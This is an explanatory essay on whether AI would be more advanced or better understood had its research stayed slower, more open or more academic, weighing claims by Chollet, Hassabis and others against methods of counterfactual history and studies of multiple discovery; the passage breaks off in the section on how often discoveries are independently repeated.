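# Would AI be more advanced or better understood if its research had been organised differently?

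## What do people claim about the path AI research did not take?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things people use their minds for, such as reading, planning or proving theorems. For roughly its first half-century, universities and public institutes did most of the research. Now a few companies lead it. They compete hard, keep many of their methods secret and release new systems every few months. Some researchers regret the change and think AI would be more advanced today, or better understood, if the work had gone more slowly, stayed open, or stayed with universities and public bodies. These are counterfactual claims, which are claims about what would have happened if something in the past had been different. The supposed difference, such as "the companies went on publishing", is called the antecedent.

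The systems at issue are mostly neural networks. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units, and its behaviour depends on how strongly those units are connected. A large network has billions of these connection strengths, called parameters, and nobody sets them by hand. In training, a computer runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A large language model (LLM) is a very big neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. Training takes an enormous amount of calculation, known in the field as compute, which is expensive. The companies that train the most capable models of their time are called frontier labs, and they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their usual stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI),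 very roughly a system that can do whatever a person can do by thinking.

### Chollet's five to ten years

In June 2024, François Chollet said that OpenAI had delayed the arrival of AGI by several years, "probably like 5-10 years". Chollet, then a researcher at Google and the creator of Keras, a software library for building neural networks, was speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*.

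He gave two reasons. OpenAI had caused what he called a "complete closing down of frontier research publishing", whereas four years earlier everyone had shared their best results. It had also set off a burst of excitement about LLMs that "sucked the oxygen out of the room", and nearly all the new people and money coming into AI went to language models instead of other approaches. Chollet estimated that a thousand times fewer people worked on AI in 2015 and 2016, but said the field moved faster then because they were exploring more directions.

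Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur who was launching a research prize with Chollet that day, had made the point about secrecy a moment earlier. He complained that OpenAI's and Google's papers on their models GPT-4 and Gemini had no technical detail, even though open sharing had produced the transformer, the network design LLMs are built on. Knoop saw the new secrecy as a bet that individual companies, rather than the wider research community, would make the next breakthrough.

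Chollet does not measure progress as most of the industry does. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by the ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Chollet separates skill from intelligence, which he defines as the ability to master something new quickly and from little data. He told Patel that a model can therefore keep gaining skills without becoming more intelligent. He expected bigger LLMs to continue to succeed commercially but never to reach AGI, and he called them "more of an off-ramp".

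His evidence was ARC, a benchmark he had designed (a benchmark is a fixed set of test problems used to score and compare models). Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet said ordinary people scored about 85%. The best language-model entry of the time reached 35%, but only by retraining itself for every puzzle, and without that step it got 1 or 2%. He thought the field was neglecting research that would combine neural networks with program search, in which a computer tries many short programs until one fits the examples. So the delay of five to ten years he claimed is a delay in reaching that kind of machine. Someone who measures progress by the work machines can do might see no delay in the same period.

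### How the research moved into companies

AI researchers usually date their field from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, in New Hampshire, in 1956. For decades afterwards governments paid for most of the work. In the United States the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, supported large laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and Britain and Japan also had public programmes. Funding rose and fell. Britain, for example, cut most of its AI funding after a hostile report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973. IBM and Bell Labs did important research too, but as late as 2010, when Demis Hassabis and two partners founded DeepMind in London, the few people who worked on AI were nearly all academics. According to *DeepMind往事* (2026), a short history of the firm by the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, Hassabis had to give up almost half of the company for its first $2.3 million.

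Companies began investing heavily in AI research in 2012. That year, Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, then auctioned their three-person firm to Google for $44 million. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind for between $400 million and $650 million, depending on the report. Google agreed to the founders' requests for an ethics board, a ban on military and surveillance uses, and considerable independence, but the board met only once, according to 凤凰网's *诺奖得主Hassabis，也要走了* (2026). Fortune reports that the sale also prompted Elon Musk and Sam Altman to join forces, and in 2015 they helped found OpenAI as a non-profit.

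Academics who took these jobs went on publishing much as before. Google researchers described the transformer in an ordinary paper in 2017, and any rival was free to use it. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes this as usual practice at Google, whose laboratories would publish papers on new language models and their methods without releasing the models to the public.

Then the models became expensive. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. In 2020 it described its model GPT-3 in a long paper, but it kept the parameters private and sold access to the model over the internet. Other groups, including the volunteers of EleutherAI and later the companies Meta and Mistral, responded by publishing their models' trained parameters, known as open weights, so that anyone could run or alter them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022,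 and it had 100 million users within two months. Google was alarmed, and in April 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain.

DeepMind's leaders tried for years to negotiate their way out of Google's control, and failed in 2021. The laboratory has had no chief executive since August 2026. Hassabis now chairs the laboratory and is chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. At an event two months before that change, he described AI as arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

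### Keeping AI in the lab, or giving it away

Hassabis, who ran DeepMind throughout this period, has a different regret from Chollet's. In August 2025 he told *The Guardian* that, if he had had his way, he would have left AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". AlphaFold is DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, for which he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The following April, in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, the interviewer Cleo Abram read the remark back to him and asked what the turn to commercial products had gained and lost.

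He told Abram that in his ideal world, the best scientists would have joined in "a kind of CERN-like effort" for the last stages of building AGI, and would have made sure they understood each step. (A group of mostly European governments jointly funds CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva.) The effort would have taken "maybe a decade or even two decades longer". Meanwhile, systems built for a single purpose, like AlphaFold, would have brought the benefits early, perhaps including cancer cures, new materials and new energy sources.

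Hassabis thinks that competition has brought AGI closer, but he would have accepted a long delay in exchange for understanding. He also sees benefits in the race. Progress is very fast, which helps the good uses of AI along with the rest, and the public gets technology only three to six months behind what the laboratories have, so society can adjust in steps. He admitted that part of his old plan rested on a wrong guess. He had expected that machines would need one, two or three further breakthroughs before they could handle language, but the transformer with some extra training was enough. He also worries about safety, and had told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep the technology safe.

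Fletcher and Khan, of Salford Business School, approach the question as historians of software. They treat each company's past as a chain of decisions and look for points where a small change would have had large effects later. They present much of what they find as hypothesis, but they are firm that OpenAI's "most consequential pathway not taken" was the open research model, which the company abandoned at GPT-3.

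Fletcher and Khan argue that once OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and kept the weights, the model became an asset to protect rather than a result for others to build on. If the company had released the weights, or researchers had formed a consortium around the model, they think more people would have experimented with it and progress would probably have been faster. Instead, they say, a handful of laboratories chase each other's benchmark scores with similar designs and data, and the same researchers circulate among them, which favours small gains over new methods. They concede that openness would have cost OpenAI a lot of money and might have broken its agreement with Microsoft. Unlike Chollet, they do not estimate how much progress was lost.

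*Pathways to AGI* also makes two criticisms that have little to do with openness. The first concerns GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, which OpenAI released in stages during 2019 while it watched for misuse. Fletcher and Khan argue that if that caution had become the norm, the company would have moved more slowly commercially but built sounder systems. The second concerns interpretability, research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained model. They think Anthropic has given it too few resources, and that the better understanding gained by giving it equal priority with capability work would also have advanced AI, leading sooner to the properties a general intelligence needs.

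Chollet, Fletcher and Khan all want openness, but Chollet misses published methods, while Fletcher and Khan miss published weights. OpenAI explained in some detail how it had built GPT-3 but did not release the model's weights. In 2023, it launched GPT-4 without publishing its methods or its weights.

### Three changes and two results

The table sorts the claims by how research would have differed (slower, more open or more academic) and by the claimed result (AI that is more advanced or better understood). "More academic" covers research at both universities and public bodies.

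| Antecedent | AI would be more advanced | AI would be better understood |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | Hassabis: no for AGI, which would come 10 to 20 years later; yes for scientific tools. Chollet: yes, with less of a rush into LLMs | Hassabis: yes. Fletcher and Khan: sounder systems, had cautious release become the norm |
| More open | Chollet: yes, as part of his 5 to 10 years. Fletcher and Khan: yes, through faster experiments and newer methods | None of them argues this directly |
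| More academic | Hassabis: no for AGI. Fletcher and Khan: yes, with a research consortium around GPT-3 | Hassabis: yes, with a CERN-like effort |

Some of these placings are rough. Chollet's second reason is about what people chose to work on, and it is in the "slower" row only because he blames a sudden rush. Hassabis is in two rows because his imagined CERN is both unhurried and public, and he does not say which of the two would produce the understanding. A slow company might do as well as his CERN, or a fast public laboratory might do no better than OpenAI. The gap in the "more open" row is a little surprising, because there is a simple argument for openness. Outsiders can study the inner workings of a model if they have its weights, but can do much less with one they can use only through a company's website.

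People who dislike the present arrangement often wish for all three changes together, and the changes need not push the same way. Hassabis himself supplies the example. In January 2026 Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, reported his view that two things were holding AI back, a shortage of components such as memory chips and the retreat from open research. "It may be a good thing that it's not as fast," Hassabis said. If he is right about the retreat, a return to open publishing would speed the field up. Three months later he was telling Abram that a careful scientific collaboration might add a decade or two. More openness would bring AGI nearer, and the academic control he favours would push it further off. (Staff at other leading laboratories have generally told Albergotti that secrecy makes no difference to speed, because people change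 employers so often that the ideas travel anyway.)

AI research has also been open without being under academic control. Between about 2012 and 2020, much of the best work came from companies that published almost as freely as universities do. Albergotti looks back on those years as a golden era, when researchers had both private money and academic freedom, and suspects that the commercial success since then may delay whatever comes after today's generative AI. People who want a return to that openness need not want universities to run the research.

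Another of Hassabis's remarks complicates the claim that slower development would have led to better understanding. In listing the benefits of the race, he told Abram that nobody can fully understand these systems until they have been "stress-tested by millions of people", however good the company's internal testing is. An AI kept in the lab for another ten years would have gone without that test.

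## How can anyone judge what would have happened?

It is hard to explain anything in the past without asking a "what if" question, though many historians distrust such questions and E. H. Carr called them "parlour games". Anyone who says that ChatGPT's success made Google merge its two AI laboratories is also making a counterfactual claim, that Google would have kept them apart or merged them later if ChatGPT had flopped. Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals. Clarifying Confusions*, argues that every causal explanation in history works this way. A historian cannot tell causes from coincidences just by listing events in order, and has to know how the outcome would have changed if an earlier event had been different.

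Even people who reject counterfactual history sometimes write it. Richard Evans, a historian of modern Germany, published a book against it, but Radick (2016), in *Experimenting with the scientific past*, found him arguing elsewhere that without the language of Social Darwinism, Nazi ideology "would not have been able to develop as it did".

Evidence can also count against a counterfactual claim. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Officials who had served under President Kennedy believed that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would never have sent missiles to Cuba if Kennedy had been firmer in earlier disputes. Evidence that came out in the Gorbachev years suggested instead that Khrushchev had sent the missiles secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared that the American navy would stop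 any ships that carried them openly.

### Six rules, and a complaint about them

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin published a well-known set of rules for counterfactuals in 1996. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, goes through all six:

1. Clarity: say exactly what changes and what follows from it, and change one cause at a time.
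2. Logical consistency: the principles that connect the change to the result must fit with each other and with the change itself.
3. Historical consistency, or the minimal-rewrite rule: alter as few well-established facts as possible. Napoleon may not have missiles.
4. Theoretical consistency: the connecting principles must agree with well-established theory.
5. Statistical consistency: they must also agree with well-established statistical patterns.
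6. Projectability: they must have further consequences that someone can check against the real world.

Some claims about AI fit the minimal-rewrite rule better than others. Chollet's scenario, in which companies kept publishing, changes little history, because they were publishing until a few years ago. Hassabis's CERN for AI changes much more, because rival companies, and probably several governments, would have had to behave quite differently for years.

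Zhao, in *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule*, suggests a reason to prefer small rewrites. Some events may have had many earlier causes that all made them more likely. To remove such an event, a historian has to change those causes too, and each of them had other effects. It soon becomes impossible to tell which change produced the new outcome. This is a hypothesis, but it fits secrecy in AI rather well. Models became expensive, investors wanted a return, and rivals were close behind, all of which encouraged secrecy. A history without the secrecy may need to remove some of those pressures, which also affected the speed of research.

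Lebow thinks rules of this kind are too demanding. He says history and politics have hardly any well-established theories to be consistent with, and the statistics often reflect their compilers' convictions. The rules also conflict with each other. Most theories in his field, international relations, concern large structures such as the balance of power, which no small change to the past could alter. Small changes usually begin with an accident, such as an assassin missing, and no theory of politics covers accidents.

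Lebow's list has eight rules. It keeps clarity and logical, historical and theoretical consistency, drops the other two, and adds several warnings. One is that a single change leads to others. If Richard Nixon had beaten Kennedy in 1960, he would probably have bombed the Cuban missile sites, risking nuclear war. But he would probably also have sent American forces to rescue the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, and then there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in. Another warning is that history can return to its old course. Two historians whom Lebow cites think the Spanish Armada could have conquered England in 1588, but that England would have thrown the Spanish out fairly soon. In the same way, OpenAI might have published everything about GPT-4, only for Google to stop publishing details of its own models a year later.

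He also warns that the probabilities of the steps in a story multiply, so a story with five steps, each with a 50% chance, has a 3% chance overall. Chollet's claim has about five steps: the laboratories publish, outsiders use what they learn, some of them try other approaches, one approach works, and it works years before anything else does. Even if each step has an 80% chance, which is generous, the whole claim has only about a one in three chance. A claim about a broad range of outcomes, such as "at least a year sooner", is therefore easier to defend than one about a particular outcome. These low odds don't show that the real course of events was inevitable, since any one detailed alternative is improbable.

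### The hard part comes after the change

Virmajoki thinks philosophers have spent too much effort on how to choose the antecedent. Whether there would have been a storm if a barometer's reading had dropped depends on why it dropped. There would have been one if the air pressure had fallen, but not if somebody had pushed the needle down with a finger. To avoid such muddles, Virmajoki suggests directly changing only the thing in question and leaving everything else as it was. The philosopher James Woodward calls such a change an intervention. It need not be likely, so someone who wants to know what difference the secrecy made can stipulate that the laboratories went on publishing.

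The hard part is tracking what happens next, though some cases are easier than others. We can easily say whether a scientist would have written a reply if the original article had never appeared, but it is much harder to say how physics would have developed without Einstein's theory of relativity or Arthur Eddington's observations of the 1919 eclipse, which supported it. A historian would have to know how widespread similar ideas were, how scientists in countries recently at war dealt with one another, and how much observations matter when scientists accept a theory. People disagree about principles like these, so Virmajoki expects them to rarely agree about the outcome.

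Lebow says "surgical" counterfactuals are unrealistic because causes are tangled together. But Lebow and Virmajoki are partly answering different questions. Virmajoki's stipulation is good enough for measuring how much difference secrecy made. People who say the companies *should* have stayed open also need to explain how the companies could have afforded it, and that explanation has to account for the tangled causes Lebow describes.

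### America without railways

*Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), by the economic historian Robert Fogel, is the classic attempt to quantify a counterfactual. Many historians had treated the railways as indispensable to American growth in the nineteenth century. Fogel asked how much poorer the country would have been in 1890 if it had never had them.

Fogel imagined the United States in 1890 without railways, with farm produce travelling by river, canal, lake, coastal ship and horse-drawn wagon. He worked out what it would have cost to move that year's actual crops this way, including the extra stocks that merchants would have needed when the canals froze. He then subtracted the actual cost of transport. The difference, which he called the social saving, came to about 2.7% of gross national product. When he assumed that Americans would have adapted by digging more canals and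 improving their roads, the figure fell to about 1.8%.

A loss of this kind can also be expressed as a counterfactual delay, meaning how much later a result would have arrived. The American economy was growing by roughly 4% a year, so it would have made up a loss of 2.7% in about eight months.

The best-known criticism came from the philosopher Jon Elster. Fogel had supported his case by suggesting that without railways there would have been a strong incentive to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. Elster replied that a society able to build cars that early would surely have built railways too. Fogel's suggestion therefore undermined the assumption that there were no railways, which it was meant to support, and so broke the second of Tetlock and Belkin's rules. Tetlock and Belkin accepted the criticism but pointed out that Elster had not shown Fogel to be wrong. Fogel's 2.7% figure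 depends on boats and wagons, not on early cars. Virmajoki goes further and sees no problem in stipulating that there were no railways while leaving the theory of invention alone.

A more serious limitation, at least for anyone copying the method, is that Fogel priced only one year's freight. His calculation doesn't measure how railways affected the growth of cities over decades, or what steelmakers and managers learned from building and running them. Research has more of these slow effects than freight, since one result makes others possible. Economists do make similar calculations for AI using production functions, formulas that relate research output to inputs such as researchers and compute.

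AI's critics could learn most from Fogel's care in specifying what would have replaced the railways. Nobody can estimate the effect of removing railways without saying whether farmers would have had extra canals. A claim about AI research without secrecy is just as vague unless it specifies what the companies would have done instead.

### Could science have turned out differently?

Fogel's canals and wagons existed, so he could look up what they cost. A different history of science may need discoveries that nobody has made. In 1999 the philosopher Ian Hacking described two camps that disagree about whether such discoveries are possible. Inevitabilists think that any successful science would have reached roughly the results we have. In 1828 the historian Thomas Macaulay wrote that "without Copernicus we should have been Copernicans", and inevitabilists often cite multiple discovery, in which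 several people independently find the same result. Contingentists think that successful science could have had different contents. Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer, for example, argued in 1985 that Thomas Hobbes, who attacked the new experimental science of the seventeenth century, might have been better received in other circumstances.

In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mohamed Mabrok (2026) makes the case for contingency by comparing science to a neural network in training. The network improves by small steps, and can reach a position where every small step makes it worse although a much better position exists far away. Mabrok argues that science gets stuck in the same way. Scientific training, journals, grants and prizes all reward work within the existing framework, and wars have pushed research in directions that suited the winners. Chollet makes a similar complaint about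 LLMs. The weakness of Mabrok's argument is that it compares our science with a better one that nobody has seen. His examples show that scientists have had strong reasons to stay within existing frameworks, but not that a better alternative was available.

Alternative histories of science are harder to make plausible than alternative general histories. A historian can have Germany win the First World War and describe a very different but believable Europe. Someone describing a successful chemistry with quite different contents would first have to work that chemistry out. The most convincing alternatives therefore stay close to real science. In his 1994 book, James Cushing could describe in detail how another version of quantum mechanics might have prevailed only because the physicist David Bohm had published that version in 1952. This supports a modest form of contingency, in which scientists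 might have found things in another order or given them different weight. Radick credits the historian Peter Bowler with a version of that idea. In Bowler's history without Darwin, biology ends up with roughly the same elements, but they arrive in a different order, which affects whether ideas are central or marginal.

For AI, a claim about timing is easier to support than a claim about a different kind of machine. Someone can argue that openness would have produced today's language models sooner by referring only to things that exist, but to show that a less crowded field would have found a better route to AGI, they would have to identify that route.

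### A genetics course from another history

Radick tried to get evidence about one such alternative by teaching it. In 1900 three botanists drew attention to Gregor Mendel's forgotten experiments on peas, and the Cambridge biologist William Bateson built a new science on them. W. F. R. Weldon of Oxford objected. Mendel had sorted his peas into yellow and green, but Weldon collected peas from commercial breeders and found every shade in between. He thought that the effect of any inherited factor depended on ancestry, the rest of the body and the surroundings. Weldon died suddenly in 1906 with his book on inheritance unfinished. Bateson's side won, and students still begin genetics with Mendel's peas.

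From 2012 Radick and two colleagues at the University of Leeds, Annie Jamieson and Jenny Lewis, ran a two-year project to find out what students would believe if Weldon had won. Jamieson wrote and taught a course that began with cases like heart disease, where genes act together with diet, smoking, age and many other factors, and treated Mendel's patterns as special cases. About thirty students took it, and about thirty others took an ordinary genetics course. Both groups answered questions before and after their courses about how far they thought genes determine what people are like. They started with similar views. Belief in genetic determinism fell by a statistically significant amount among Jamieson's students and stayed the same among the others.

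Radick acknowledges the flaws. Jamieson's students were mostly second-year philosophers who came to nine extra lectures. The comparison group were first-year biologists who had more than thirty lectures, laboratory work and a different teacher. The philosophers might have changed their minds after any thoughtful course on the subject. Radick calls the study a pilot and doesn't want to make too much of the statistics.

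Even a perfect version would answer only part of the original question. It would show that people can teach Weldon's approach now, using examples such as the hormone leptin, which biologists discovered in a world where Mendel's side had won. It could not show that Weldon's followers would have made those discoveries, or made them as fast. Radick changed how students understood genetics, which is separate from how quickly genetics would have advanced, and people who argue about AI often confuse the two.

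### When history treats two groups differently

Sometimes an event changes conditions for some researchers but not for similar ones, and the second group shows roughly what would have happened to the first without the event. Economists call this a natural experiment. They often analyse it using difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in the affected group with the change in the unaffected one.

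In an invented example, a company in 2024 lets universities in one country study the weights of its best model, but not universities in the country next door. Someone counts the interpretability papers each country produces in the year before and the year after.

| | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with access | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| Country without access | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +15 |

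The company should not credit access with all 30 extra papers, because the subject was growing anyway and the neighbour gained 15 without access. If the first country would also have gained 15, it would have produced 55 papers in 2025 without access. It produced 70, so access added 15. Comparing the two countries only in 2025 would have suggested a gain of 5, because the first country started with fewer papers.

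The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event, which nobody can observe. Researchers check whether the groups changed in parallel in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more plausible but still unproven. The method also assumes that the event doesn't affect the comparison group. If the neighbouring country's best researchers moved across the border to use the model, the neighbour's count would fall and access would look more useful than it was. If they built on the new papers, the neighbour's count would rise and access would look less useful than it was.

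This is why natural experiments provide better evidence about parts of AI research than about the whole. When only some researchers gain access to a tool, a dataset or a grant, their work can be compared with that of researchers who didn't. But when the leading laboratories stopped publishing, the change affected almost everyone at once, and there is no separate AI field in which they continued to publish that could serve as a comparison. Anyone who uses evidence about a part to support a claim about the whole has to justify that generalisation.

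### Running history again

A computer might be able to supply the missing second field. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) propose something like this for mathematics. They imagine a thousand separate communities of AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks. Each community would begin with different concepts, goals or standards of proof and develop its own mathematics. If an idea such as group theory kept appearing, that would suggest it is hard to avoid, whereas an idea that appeared in only a few communities might be an accident of human history. They also suggest a modest first trial, in which several communities study simple networks of points and lines under different rules for recording examples and guesses.

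Hadari and Koberda list several difficulties. Two communities may have the same idea in forms so different that nobody recognises them as the same. An idea may also recur only because all the communities run on similar models with similar training.

Another of their suggestions is to train the agents only on texts from before some date and compare what they develop with what people did next. Models of that kind already exist. Willison's *Introducing talkie* (April 2026) describes one with 13 billion parameters, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on English texts published before 1931. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, its makers also provide a modern model with the same design and training compute for comparison. Hassabis has suggested testing whether a model trained on nothing later than 1911 could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The Decoder's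 *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our world looks like in 2026* describes questions like this as the main motive for the talkie project, and as ones for larger models to answer.

The results so far mostly concern whether such models contain information from after their cut-off dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cut-off of 1913. The test measured how predictable descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 were for each model. Events after the cut-off were less predictable for historical models, while old and recent events were about equally predictable for a modern model. Keeping later data out of the training texts takes care, though. The standard version of GPT-1900, another historical model, was trained on some later data, so its makers had to produce a separate version, *GPT-1900 D34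 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*.

Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't work well, although it would be much cheaper. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when a question is connected to later events only by cause and effect. Methods for deleting knowledge from a trained model have a similar weakness. According to *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), a counterfactual simulation needs the model to write as if it had never known something, not just avoid mentioning it.

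*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) demonstrates the problem with three real scientific disputes, such as Einstein against Hendrik Lorentz, and two invented ones. The researchers asked an open-weight model which of the two rival theories in each dispute reinterpreted the evidence. With the names left in, the model was right in 87% of 60 trials. With every name disguised, it was right in 48%, and guessing would have scored 50%. The researchers concluded that the model behaved as if it was remembering the answers rather than judging. However, it still got Einstein's case right every time with the names disguised. It also did well on the invented disputes when the names were left in, and it can't have read about those, so perhaps the names also helped it follow the arguments. Still, a simulation that used such a model to test whether relativity was inevitable would be close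 to worthless.

AI's recent past would be especially awkward to rerun with AI agents. A model trained on texts up to 2016 would not have read about the transformer, which was introduced in 2017, but the model would very probably be a transformer itself. The agents would also have no salaries, investors or rivals unless the experimenters simulated them, and the effect of competition would then depend heavily on how they did so.

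### Hindsight and convenient histories

Hindsight bias makes it hard for people who know how events ended to remember that they were once unsure, and the ending starts to look inevitable. Lebow's example is the peaceful end of the Cold War, which hardly any theorists predicted but many later said followed naturally from their theories. Judgements also depend on how a question is worded. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign-policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis had become inevitable, and also when every more violent outcome had become impossible. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the experts saw more room for a different outcome when they were asked about the violent ones.

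In AI, this bias favours the way research is organised now. LLMs succeeded, so the companies' bet on them looks obvious. Yet even Hassabis, who was as well placed to know as anyone, had expected progress on language to take longer.

People can just as easily make the opposite error, because vivid alternatives seem more likely simply because someone has described them. When Tetlock and Lebow gave experts several points at which the crisis could have gone another way, the experts thought the real outcome less inevitable, and less inevitable still when they were also given arguments for each point. A well-told story about how AI might have developed will therefore persuade people whether or not it is true.

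Tetlock and Belkin worried about "counterfactuals of convenience", which people choose because they support what they already believe. Lebow says these were common in Western studies of the Soviet Union. The best-known claims about AI deserve some suspicion for the same reason. Chollet thinks the field neglected the approach he favours, and he measures the loss with a benchmark he designed. Hassabis is a scientist and would have liked scientists to be in charge. They may still be right, and people with strong views about a field often know it best. But the risk of bias is a good reason to settle the terms of a claim before looking at the evidence.

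### Making "secrecy set AI back" testable

As it stands, nobody can test "secrecy set AI back", because it doesn't say whose secrecy, since when, compared with what, or how far back. A testable version needs an antecedent, a start date, the behaviour that replaces what really happened, an outcome measure (the quantity used to compare the two histories) and an end date. For example:

> Suppose that from March 2023 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published each new model's design, training methods and data sources within six months of its release, while keeping the weights private and without changing their research spending. Then the best score any AI system had reached by December 2026 on a fixed set of unfamiliar puzzles would have come at least a year earlier.

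OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023. The "if" clause covers Chollet's complaint about methods but not Fletcher and Khan's about weights. The replacement behaviour favours critics of secrecy because it assumes the companies could publish everything without losing money. Anyone who thinks openness would have driven investors away could write a second version with lower spending and see whether the year changes.

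The outcome measure follows Chollet's idea of progress, which is the ability to cope with something new. Someone who cares about useful work would test AI on a set of jobs instead, and might get a different answer. A claim that AI would be better *understood* needs another measure, such as how well researchers can predict a model's behaviour in a new situation from what they see inside it. The end date matters because Chollet's original claim was about when AGI would arrive, and nobody can say whether AGI is five years late until it exists.

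Nobody can observe what would have happened if the companies had published, but the claim that secrecy delays research by a year has consequences that can be checked against what did happen, as Tetlock and Belkin's sixth rule requires. If the claim is right, rivals should usually need a long time to match a method that one laboratory has kept secret, and much less time to match a published one. Research outside the companies should also have slowed after March 2023 on topics that depend on unpublished details, compared with topics that don't. But if the laboratory staff who spoke to Albergotti are right that ideas spread anyway, rivals will have caught up within months, and a year is too high an estimate.

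## Would the main discoveries have been made anyway?

When a laboratory keeps a method secret, outsiders lack it only until someone else rediscovers it. Similarly, if a laboratory had worked more slowly or never existed, the field would have waited for its discoveries only until another group made them. Estimating the delay therefore requires judging how close other groups were.

In many famous cases, more than one person made the same discovery independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each worked out calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such discoveries, including sunspots, which four astronomers found in 1611. Ogburn thought that some inventions become almost inevitable once a society has the parts, as the steamboat did once people had boats and steam engines.

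The sociologist Robert Merton went further, writing in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted by the economist Don Patinkin, 1989). In Merton's view, when a discovery has only one author, it is usually because the others saw the answer in print and stopped looking. One of his arguments, as the historian John Hedley Brooke describes it, is that scientists would hardly worry so much about being first if they thought nobody else was close. That is reasonable, but Merton's claim is very hard to refute, because he can explain away any lone discovery by saying that the others stopped early.

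Merton was more careful about the word "inevitable" than many people who cite him. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he says that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others tried and failed. He warned that if funders paid just one group to work on each problem to avoid duplication, a discovery might not come at all in a given period.

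### When are two discoveries the same?

Lists of multiples can overcount by treating different results as the same discovery. Ogburn and Thomas credit the idea that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas to both Immanuel Kant, in 1755, and Pierre-Simon Laplace, in 1796. They admit that Laplace's version was more scientific. The 41-year gap is also hardly evidence that the idea was about to appear anyway.

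Economists have long argued about whether others independently found the theory in John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936, which explained how mass unemployment can persist. Some say that Michał Kalecki in Poland and a group of economists in Stockholm did. Patinkin disagrees, saying that they were mostly working on other problems and that where they touched on Keynes's problem, it was not part of their "central message". A reply, *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944*, objects that this "central message" test neglects the sociology that Merton's idea came from. The test is strict, but it suits questions about delay, because other researchers may not build on a remark that its own author did not think important.

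There are similar disputes about inventions. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the law professor Mark Lemley points out that Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on the same day as Elisha Gray, and that Bell's telephone did not yet work. John Howells and Ron Katznelson, in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), say Lemley has the facts wrong about several other inventors, including Thomas Edison, James Watt and the Wright brothers.

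In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tried to replace such judgements with a calculation. They used the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a paper without also citing the older work it built on. They picked 12,564 influential papers with high scores from a database of over 40 million articles, and counted two as a multiple discovery if both had displaced the same older paper. They found 624 multiples and concluded that breakthroughs do not depend on isolated genius.

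Whether two discoveries count as "the same" depends on the outcome measure, as one of their examples shows. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately proved that no mechanical procedure can settle every question in logic. But only Turing's proof described an imaginary machine that later became the standard model of a computer. Without Turing, logic would have lost almost nothing, but computing might have been delayed by years. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out another problem with the method, which is that the index can completely miss a simultaneous discovery if one of the papers cites the other.

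### How often does somebody else get there?

Lists of examples can't show how common multiple discovery is, because they leave out the discoveries that only one person made. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, collects several estimates of the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had beaten them to the result they were working on. Since people were on average about halfway through their projects, Clancy doubles this to roughly 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit protein structures in a shared database before publishing, the figure is 2.9%. Disputes at the American patent office suggest a rate of only about 0.02% for inventions.

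These numbers are low. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea stays at 2 or 3% a year, it is more likely than not that nobody else will publish it in the next twenty years.

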